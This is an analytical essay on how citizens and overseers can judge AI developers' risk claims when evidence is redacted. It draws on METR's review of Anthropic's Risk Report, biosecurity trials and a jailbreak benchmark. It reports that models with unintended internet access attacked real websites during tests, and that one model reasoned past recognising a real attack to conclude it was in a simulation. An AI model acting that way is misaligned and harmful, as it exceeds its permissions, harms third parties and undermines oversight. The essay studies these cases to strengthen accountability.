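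A pathologist who classes every borderline slide as harmless will miss some cancers, which could lead to weak regulation, while one who classes them all as cancer will raise some false alarms and may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve the problem, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other damage that a specialist would recognise. Someone who knew only the statistical rule for comparing the groups would have missed these problems.

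Grading a model's answers is probably no easier than classifying tumours. Suppose the invented developer's graders rejected three borderline plans that a more cautious team would have counted as successes. Counting them would raise the result to 6 in 60, and the model would cross the threshold even under the lenient rule. Citizens could know the 10% threshold and the decision rule without knowing how close the case was.

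Douglas found another value judgment in how scientists interpreted the dioxin results. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, which could mean that small doses are safe. It could also mean that 50 rats were too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not, such as the United States.

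The hypothetical developer makes a similar assumption when it infers "risk low" from a success rate below 10%. An attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 5%, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. That may be harmless if the attacker can't tell a working plan from the flawed ones. Whether the attacker can tell is a factual question, but the public should help decide how much doubt about the answer to tolerate.

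Lazar's requirements also go beyond rules. He says citizens need to know whether a decision rests on appropriate evidence and whether it is robust, meaning that a small change in the inputs would not have reversed it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives the same interpretation of Lazar. The invented result is not robust, because either a different decision rule or three stricter grades would change the conclusion.

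To judge the developer's decision, citizens would therefore need at least:

- the threshold, who chose it, and why;
- the decision rule, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the results;
- the number of attempts and successes;
- a general description of a success, and how often graders disagreed about one;
- the developer's reasons for thinking that a model below the threshold poses little risk.

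None of this requires disclosing the content of the tasks, though a general description of success could come close to doing so. The developer might also have to show legislators examples of borderline answers in private. Christiano would point out that most voters would read none of it. They would still benefit if journalists, opposition politicians and campaign groups read it and argued about it in public.

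Legislators also need reasons they can give to the public, because they make rules that bind other people. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* argues that citizens who impose their will on others owe them reasons those others can understand. A legislator who votes to permit a model should be able to tell her constituents why the remaining danger is acceptable. If the developer has told her only that the risk is "low", she can tell them that the company was satisfied but not why.

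### Secrets with public rules

Some material will stay secret even from most legislators. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) observes that some policies work only if the government keeps them secret, but citizens can't hold a government responsible for what they don't know. He proposes that a secret can be legitimate if the decision to keep it was public. Citizens or their representatives have to debate and approve the rules on what officials may hide, for how long, and who may look. This is *second-order publicity*, in which the public knows about the secrecy and has accepted the reasons for it without knowing the secret.

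For example, people can argue about whether the police should have unmarked cars, and on which roads, without knowing which cars they are.

A developer's own redaction policy doesn't meet this standard even when it is published, because the company can rewrite it and the public has no vote on it. The redaction clause in California's Senate Bill 53 has a better claim, since an elected legislature passed it. Even so, citizens who approve a rule allowing "necessary" redactions can't see whether a particular redaction is necessary. Second-order publicity can make the rule legitimate, but someone still has to check that the developer follows it.

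### Worst-case data on chemical plants

The United States tried something like this with chemical plants. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that handle large amounts of certain dangerous substances must give the EPA a risk management plan, which includes an estimate of how a worst-case accident would affect the surrounding area. That estimate is useful to the people who live there, but also to a terrorist choosing a target. The growth of the internet made this conflict acute in the late 1990s, because anyone in the world could have searched the estimates for the deadliest plants.

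Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which combined restrictions with several kinds of access:

- For up to a year, nobody could obtain the worst-case data through a freedom of information request. In that time the President had to assess how much posting it online would increase the risk of terrorism, and how far disclosure encouraged plants to prevent accidents. The permanent rules had to take account of both.
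- Any member of the public could then read paper copies for a limited number of plants anywhere in the country.
- State and local officials could get the data for official use, and qualified researchers, including those from public interest groups, could get it with the plants' names. Officials and researchers who deliberately leaked it faced fines of up to $1 million a year but not prison.
- Most plants had to hold a public meeting within 180 days to discuss what their plans meant for the neighbourhood, with a summary of the worst-case data. Small businesses could post a summary instead.
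- The President had to reconsider the rules within six years, and publish an explanation if he left them unchanged.

The EPA and the Justice Department issued the detailed regulations in August 2000 (EPA, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, 2000). The current regulations still require at least 50 reading rooms (eCFR, *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*). A visitor who shows photo identification can read the data for up to 10 plants a month and take notes, but can't make copies (EPA, *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*).

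The main danger came from collecting the data, so the government could use a monthly limit to slow down collection without hiding any single plant from its neighbours. A resident worried about the plant down the road can learn everything in its worst-case analysis in an afternoon, while a terrorist who wanted to rank all of the nearly 12,000 plants now in the programme would need 100 years.

Lawmakers also debated the secrecy rules in public. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record, one member called the bill a balanced, bipartisan measure that would inform local citizens and protect national security. But votes for the bill are not clear evidence that members approved of the secrecy rules. The bill also removed propane and similar fuels from the programme, and some members may have voted for it mainly for that reason, since a separate House bill to remove those fuels had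 145 co-sponsors.

If there were any reason to keep the hypothetical developer's threshold, results and grading disagreements off the internet, legislators or even ordinary citizens could read them in a reading room. A reading room would be less suitable for the test tasks, because a single correct answer about a weapon could be dangerous, and a reader who can take notes could carry it out of the building.

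The EPA later restricted other information about the same plants with much less debate. On March 1, 2024, it opened an online tool with a map and other public data about them, but the tool was gone by April 2025. Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) records the members' request to restore the tool. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reports that the agency removed it quietly after the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups asked it to, citing security. The industry groups may have been right about the security risk, but residents learned of the decision only after the agency had made it.

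In February 2026 the EPA proposed new rules that would, according to the National Law Review, leave the map out of the tool, limit searches to the name of a county or plant, and end plants' duty to give hazard information to members of the public on request. The Heritage Foundation (2026) told the agency that too much transparency could undermine national security. Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, opposed the proposal on behalf of a network that campaigns for communities' right to know. The agency's request for comments gave both sides a chance to object to the secrecy rules themselves, as second-order publicity requires, but it came a year after the map had disappeared.

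### When a demand for open methods excludes good evidence

Governments should not ignore a study just because its methods or data are secret. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that moved toward ignoring such studies. It required the agency, when making important decisions, to give more weight to studies whose underlying data on doses and effects outsiders could reanalyse. The EPA presented the rule as a transparency measure, and the rule let the agency's administrator grant exemptions.

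Much of the best evidence on pollution comes from health records that researchers have promised to keep confidential. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. It became a basis for US limits on fine-particle pollution. The researchers couldn't publish their participants' records, but they let an independent team reanalyse the data, and in 2000 that team confirmed the main result. Critics feared that the EPA's rule would let the agency discount studies like this one and so weaken limits that the evidence supported.

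A federal court in Montana vacated the rule on February 1, 2021, less than a month after the agency published it. The case was about the EPA's legal authority to make the rule, so the court didn't decide whether it would have improved the agency's science.

A company could use the same argument against AI regulation. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon but can't publish the tests. The developer could object that no legislature should restrict a product based on secret evidence, which would sound democratic. But a legislature that accepted this objection would have to ignore the evidence in the cases where publishing it would be most dangerous.

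Legislators can reasonably ask for more openness from a developer that wants permission to impose a risk than from someone who warns of one, even though an unnecessary restriction also harms the developer's business and the people its model would have helped. That harm belongs in the calculation, as *D*. But a legislature can restrict a model because of a secret warning, have a committee examine the evidence in private, and lift the restriction if the evidence is poor. If it permits a model because of a secret reassurance that turns out to be wrong, the model may do harm before anyone examines the evidence.

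## What it takes to hold a developer to account for a risk claim

When legislators permit a model because its developer rated the risk "low", somebody should be able to challenge that rating. On the accountability ground, the developer owes answers to a person or body with the power to challenge it. The challenger needs enough information to argue with the developer, which is usually more than a customer needs to choose a product.

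### Informing, questioning and judging

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave an influential analysis of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the person or body the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. It has three stages:

1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, and has to explain and justify it.
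2. The forum can question the actor, both about the conduct and about whether the information is adequate.
3. The forum judges the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity.

Bovens did not think that transparency alone amounts to accountability, because a company can publish a document that no forum ever examines.

A developer that publishes a bare conclusion completes only part of the first stage. The invented developer informs people when it announces "threshold not crossed, risk low", but it explains and justifies nothing. In the second stage, a forum that has read only that line can ask how the developer knows, but if the developer replies that it tested the model carefully, the forum can't tell whether that is a good answer. If the forum knew about the 3 successes in 60 attempts, it could ask why the developer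 stopped at 60, who graded the answers and how many were borderline. It could then judge the developer on more than whether the company sounded honest.

Redaction doesn't always prevent accountability. A court that starts with only a one-line conclusion can order the company to hand over the records behind it. The accountability ground depends on what the forum can obtain, whether or not the public can read it. But most people who read risk reports, including journalists, campaigners and outside researchers, can't compel a developer to tell them anything, so they can question only what it chose to publish.

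### A survey of sixteen employees

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report went through most of these stages, because METR reviewed it with access to unpublished material. It covers AI models that could do research and development on their own, fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries or to accelerate AI progress itself. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low". It argued that the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company (a grade it calls L4), and so was not close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other important fields.

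Anthropic published a table of evidence, some of which counted against its own case. On one internal set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. On another, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.6 would mean the test could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher.

That left Anthropic relying mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. The company asked them whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tooling (the software that lets a model use a computer and work through long tasks) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation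 to set priorities.

An outsider can question evidence like this. She might ask why the risk was still "very low" after the model had passed the score Anthropic chose for ruling out the danger. She might also ask how far the model was from transforming research if the median respondent thought it had doubled their productivity. But she could not check the sentence about the 16 participants, which METR found to be inaccurate.

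### What METR had to see

Anthropic gave METR a supplementary document containing the survey questions, details of the company's follow-up with participants, some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress, and an internal review of the report. METR could also discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared messaging channel. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each issue as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim. A critical issue would make METR disagree with the main conclusion, and METR found none.

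| METR's finding | METR's grade | What METR had to see |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer to the key question was "under 50%" | Significant | The questionnaire |
| Five of the 16 first gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them | Minor | The public system card |
| One of those five never directly answered the question | Significant | Correspondence with Anthropic |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | The questionnaire |
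| Anthropic asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements but left out "modest" in the report | Minor | The questionnaire and the public report |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | The public report |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant | METR's earlier research |
| AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it | Significant | The public report |
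| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research is a good early proxy for other fields | Significant | The public report |

The first finding limits what the survey could show. Anthropic's public description mentioned "over 50% probability", so a careful reader could tell that nobody thought the replacement more likely than not, but not that the lowest answer staff could give was "under 50%". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%. A 40% chance of replacing a junior researcher is poor support for the words "very low", even though it is not a 40% chance of catastrophe. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting staff write in any percentage.

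Anthropic had already disclosed the five changed answers in the system card for Opus 4.6, where it explained that these respondents had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But someone who read only the Risk Report would not have known that nearly a third of the participants had first given a less reassuring answer.

Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that understated the risk, nobody would have found out. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It saw no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations, so it too was relying on Anthropic's account of them.

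METR learned about the missing answer from Anthropic, which explained in correspondence that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but then the respondent didn't answer no to the question asked. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. The correction wouldn't have changed many readers' view of the risk, but it concerned the main result of the main piece of evidence, and nobody could have made it from the published documents.

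The survey's wording was a smaller problem. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and staff read in its opening line that their answers were a main input to the decision on whether the model required that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Leaving out "modest" made the result sound slightly stronger, since a model that falls short with modest improvements might succeed with large ones.

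The small sample mattered too. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 19% of the time. (Anthropic's sample was not random, since the company deliberately included people in different roles.)

METR doubted self-assessment partly because of its own 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by about 19%. Staff who made the same mistake would overrate Opus 4.6, which is the safer error in a survey meant to rule out danger. But METR was concerned that such answers are unreliable in general, especially about what a model could do with better tools that nobody has built yet.

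Later evidence gives some support to that concern. Constantin reports that in August, with stronger models in use, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The median respondent in February had already claimed a doubling. The two measures differ, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

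A well-informed reader of the public report could have made three of METR's five significant criticisms. The other two concern what the survey asked and what one person answered, which an outsider could only have guessed. Publishing these details would not obviously help anyone cause harm.

### The terms of the review

METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication. Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic removed any. Anthropic removed nothing, but it also had a general power to veto publication, which METR attributed to the review process still being a pilot. METR hopes to limit such control to redactions in future.

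Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed a missing review if the company had used its veto. Still, a reviewer who knows that a harsh draft may never be published has a reason to soften it. METR's published verdict was not soft, but readers have no earlier draft to compare it with. METR's *Featured Research* page says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic have given it access to models and tokens (units of model use).

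In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not published, including two internal test suites, the monitoring results and the survey itself. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. In March, by contrast, METR (2026) had worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model. The later section contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, which makes it sound more open than it was, because a one-sentence summary of a survey doesn't show readers where material is missing, as a blacked-out paragraph does.

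METR wrote two versions of its review. In the original, it assessed the report as it stood on April 27, and in the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the participants and restore the word "modest". METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the original. In the updated version, METR no longer counts the missing answer as a problem, so someone who read only that version's summary would see that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

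METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a different project that it began in February 2026 to study AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to METR's announcement, which is reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the redactions matter, even though they can't see what was redacted.

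Anthropic also held a veto over the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. That review covered the threat labeled "sabotage" in the February edition and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the August edition.

The August edition also included a review by one of Anthropic's own models. The company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the material candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The model also criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that the model rated among the most informative about the models' alignment, when the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them. The review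 is useful because outsiders can learn from it that an important incident is missing. But the model isn't much of a forum for holding Anthropic to account, since Anthropic trained it, chose what it could see and decided what to do with its answer.

### Who could impose consequences

METR could question Anthropic and judge its answers, but it had no formal power over the company. The foreseeable consequences of its judgment were some unflattering publicity and a corrected sentence. METR published its review on May 8, more than two months after the report came out. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

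Other bodies have more power but have seen or asked for less. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August edition, and thezvi thought it should at least do so for the next. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

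A forum also needs a standard to judge by, and developers have mostly written vague ones. Stelling and her co-authors scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Without one, an outsider can't show that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, and they measure what companies wrote down, which may be less than what they do.

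Developers can also change the standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and by August it covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Constantin reports that Anthropic judged that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the narrower definition, but a forum that applied the old wording might have found that the same models met the threshold.

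thezvi wrote that he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to find a way around a threshold that its model crosses harmlessly, and to act as if a dangerous model had crossed one even when it technically hadn't. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made good decisions about what to release. That is a compliment to their judgment, but accountability is supposed to work for people who don't share his confidence in it.

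Even the rating can be unclear. According to Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, with less confidence than before. Its February report listed the same risk as "very low" in the summary table but "low for the time being" elsewhere. A forum would have to ask the company whether the rating had changed.

### A true conclusion and a justified one

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It wrote that, based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. These judgments are consistent because a conclusion can be true even when the evidence given for it doesn't justify it.

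Plato drew this distinction in the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates describes a skilled speaker who persuades jurors of something only an eyewitness could know. If the jurors reach the right verdict, they have a true belief but not knowledge.

METR reached its own verdict mainly on outside evidence. It had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, including on long software tasks, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also gave METR private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not enough on its own.

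Anthropic could not have had some of that outside evidence when it released the model, because months of uneventful public use can reassure people only after the developer has taken the risk of release. The survey would have been just as weak if the release had gone badly, but far more people would have cared about its weakness.

A forum has reason to object to a poor survey even if the risk really was very low and, as the developer might reply, nobody was wronged, because the forum has to think about the next model too. Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, and a developer calls every model "low risk" without testing any of them. It will be right 19 times out of 20, but it will also call the dangerous model low risk. A forum that checked only whether each conclusion was true would probably approve of this developer for years, whereas asking for the justification would reveal at the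 first model that the developer had done no testing.

A conclusion can also be justified but false. A developer may run a large, well-designed test and still miss a danger that nobody could reasonably have expected it to find. It would owe people help and a correction, but deserve less blame than a developer that guessed correctly. This fits Bovens's definition, which requires the actor to justify its conduct, because whether a careful judgment is true depends partly on luck.

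If a developer discloses a risk conclusion without its methods, someone who later learns that the conclusion was true still won't know whether the developer had good reasons for it.

### Judging by results

Some forms of accountability don't require disclosing methods. If a weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Anyone with a rain gauge can check this, even if the service keeps its computer models secret. A developer could similarly propose to publish its conclusions, withhold its methods, and let people compare the conclusions with what happens. This would protect dangerous information and reward developers for being right instead of for writing persuasive reports.

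Checking a claim against later events can work when the claim is about what a model will soon be able to do. Anthropic's staff were forecasting what improvements could achieve within three months, so people could partly check their answers by May. METR relied on this kind of evidence when it cited the lack of credible reports. The check was imperfect because nobody may have tried hard to turn Opus 4.6 into a junior researcher.

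A developer's record is too short to test its claims about catastrophic risk. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000, a forum would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Pooling the records of five similar companies would reduce that to about 600 years. Both figures assume that the risk stays the same, but developers replace their models every few months.

If the catastrophe does happen, the judgment comes too late to prevent it, and no penalty would be large enough. In its February report, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster of that size, and a precaution would reduce the chance of it by 1 in 1,000. The precaution would be worth $16 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the owners, who can lose no more than the company is worth. A company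 that cared only about its owners would skip the precaution if it cost more than $1 billion.

Stelling and colleagues argue that traditional high-risk industries improved their safety practices partly by studying accidents, but that an irreversible or global disaster would leave little opportunity to apply the lesson.

#### Near misses

A forum could instead look at smaller failures, which happen more often and leave time to correct them. But a failure that causes no visible harm may stay hidden, as one did in Anthropic's work on biological weapons.

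Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs meant to stop its models from helping with such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logs. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model search the contractors' messages. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that were not explained by the work of its own teams or by deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

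On results alone, then, the February rating of this risk as very low looked fine. But the February report had not considered these platforms at all, so in August Anthropic revised its rating for February to "low". The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public, which it could probably have avoided. METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and might not have found the problem if it had, since Anthropic didn't know about it either. A forum that questions a developer about its methods can't learn from it about faults the developer hasn't found.

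Anthropic was also slow to notice when its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and attacked real websites in three incidents. The office of US Representative Casar wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

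The letter is an example of Bovens's second stage, because the congressman's office was not satisfied with Anthropic's first set of answers. The office objected that nothing in them suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It also asked again about evidence other than transcripts. In one test, Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. If a model can reason its way past a correct conclusion, its written reasoning may be a poor guide to what it will do. A count of known incidents can't settle that concern, so Anthropic would have to explain how it looks for incidents and what kinds its search would miss.

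## Which parts of a method can be published safely

A developer can answer many of a critic's questions without revealing anything dangerous. METR needed the wording of Anthropic's staff survey to see what was wrong with it, and that wording posed no evident hazard. In the H5N1 papers, by contrast, the mutations were both the evidence for the findings and the dangerous information. A developer that withholds all its methods withholds safe material along with dangerous material, although it could usually separate them.

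*Evaluative information* helps a reader judge whether a test supports a conclusion. One way to distinguish it from operational detail is to ask whether a passage would help someone make a weapon. Knowing that the developer made 60 attempts would not help, but reading the model's best answer might.

| Part of the method | What a reader can judge with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
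| Number of attempts or participants | Whether chance could explain the result | Almost nothing |
| Comparison group | Whether the AI made a difference, or whether a score is high | Almost nothing |
| Threshold and decision rule | Whether the result fits the conclusion | Almost nothing |
| Result that would have reversed the conclusion | Whether the developer could have failed its own test | Almost nothing |
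| Who ran, graded and paid for the test | Competence and interests | Little, though named staff could face harassment |
| Model version and active safeguards | Whether the result applies to the model on sale | A little, if an easier version is available |
| General description of the tasks | Whether the test resembles the danger | Usually little |
| Full content of the tasks | Whether the questions and answer key are sound | Sometimes learn which problems to solve |
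| Prompts that got past safeguards | How hard the testers tried | Reuse them |
| Successful answers and laboratory protocols | Whether a "success" deserved the name | Possibly follow them |

### A trial of laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, which was the study's main outcome.

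If the researchers had published only a conclusion, it might have been "AI gave novices no significant help". That would have been true, and many readers would have taken it as good news about AI and biological weapons. The numbers support a much weaker claim:

- With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter, or with AI more than doubling it.
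- The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because far fewer people succeeded, they later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.
- In an analysis they devised afterwards, which pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

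The result also depended on which participants were counted. On one of the three core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Someone could quote the first comparison to reassure people or the second to alarm them. The researchers had registered their main outcome before the trial, and their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI, so readers can check that they didn't pick the comparison to suit a conclusion.

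They also disclosed changes of plan. After the trial, but before they knew which group each result came from, they lowered the pass mark for one task to match what their own staff could achieve. A sceptical reader may dislike this change, but can see when and why they made it.

The paper also discloses possible conflicts of interest. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, and employees of several AI companies helped with the study design. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

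The list of models is useful too. Participants got access to the newest one on August 18, 2025, so a reader in late 2026 can tell that the trial did not cover current models. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

None of this information would help anyone make a virus, but it doesn't show whether the tasks were a good model of what a weapon-maker would have to do. Readers need to know some of a test's content to judge that, because sample sizes and decision rules mostly show whether the researchers ran the test well.

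### Describing a test without printing it

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard that addresses this problem for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model) on chemical and biological dangers. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, they settled on 28 criteria. Most cover evaluative information, such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and how often they disagreed, the scores of human experts, and what evidence would have reversed the conclusion. The report should also state how long staff had to consider the results before release. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer with a poor test can meet it by disclosing the test's faults.

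For sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues suggest three ways to tell readers something without telling them everything:

1. **Redact an example but show its difficulty.** In their invented sample, they black out the dangerous parts of a question and its answer. Readers can still see what kind of answer the question demanded, roughly how many words are missing, and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test.
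2. **Report effort instead of technique.** A developer can publish how many ways its testers tried to get past the safeguards, and how many hours they spent, without describing any of the ways.
3. **Show the rest to an independent body.** The developer can give sensitive details to an organisation such as a government AI institute and print that body's statement about them in the report.

More general advice on reporting can lead to too much disclosure on dangerous subjects. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) review 68 papers on reporting AI evaluations and recommend making the prompts available so that other researchers can repeat a test. That is a good default for a mathematics test, but a prompt that gets weapons advice from a model is operational detail.

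Developers have also left out much that was not dangerous. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predated the standard. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were each met, in full or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and stating concretely what would have falsified the conclusion. Safety doesn't explain the failure to say what would have falsified the conclusion. It might explain some gaps in the other two, though OpenAI had published a partly redacted example question in 2024.

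Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, which were already public, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version.)
- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving laboratory problems, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's designers later recommended, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.
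- Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether it required recalling facts or planning.

Anthropic could have fixed the last problem by adding a sentence on what answering the questions required. Google DeepMind had even less reason to leave out the experts' scores, since an attacker could already look them up.

The three people who made this comparison had all helped write the standard they applied, and Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory trial. Other experts might choose different criteria, but the missing scores affect a reader's conclusion even if the reader doesn't accept the whole list.

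### Publishing the scores but not the attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, so a test of jailbreaks has to contain working attacks. Publishing the test in full would make those attacks available to anyone. Developers could also train their models to resist those particular prompts without making the models much safer in general.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, divided up such a test. MLCommons sent 264 plain requests, covering 11 categories of harm, to eight models that anyone can download, then disguised the requests with known jailbreaks and sent them again. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

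| Published | Kept for authorised auditors and researchers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade, and how much worse it did under attack | Each model's results by category of harm or type of attack |
| Results by category of harm, and by broad type of attack, averaged across models | The specific attacks, the disguised prompts and the code |
| The scoring rubric and the rules for calling a response unsafe | The automated judge's prompts, component models and decision thresholds |
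| The judge's error rates | Full records of responses and scores |

MLCommons used an automated judge made of AI models to decide which responses were unsafe. The judge's error rates are probably the most useful thing MLCommons published. Checked against human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Maple and colleagues warn that these errors make the percentages of unsafe responses imprecise.

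An outsider can also check these figures against each other with simple arithmetic, without seeing any jailbreaks. If the judge wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses, it should report at least 37.9% as unsafe even when every response is safe. But it reported only 18.65% in the attacked condition. Either the judge behaved quite differently on the benchmark than on the 859 human-labelled responses, or one of the figures measures something other than its description suggests.

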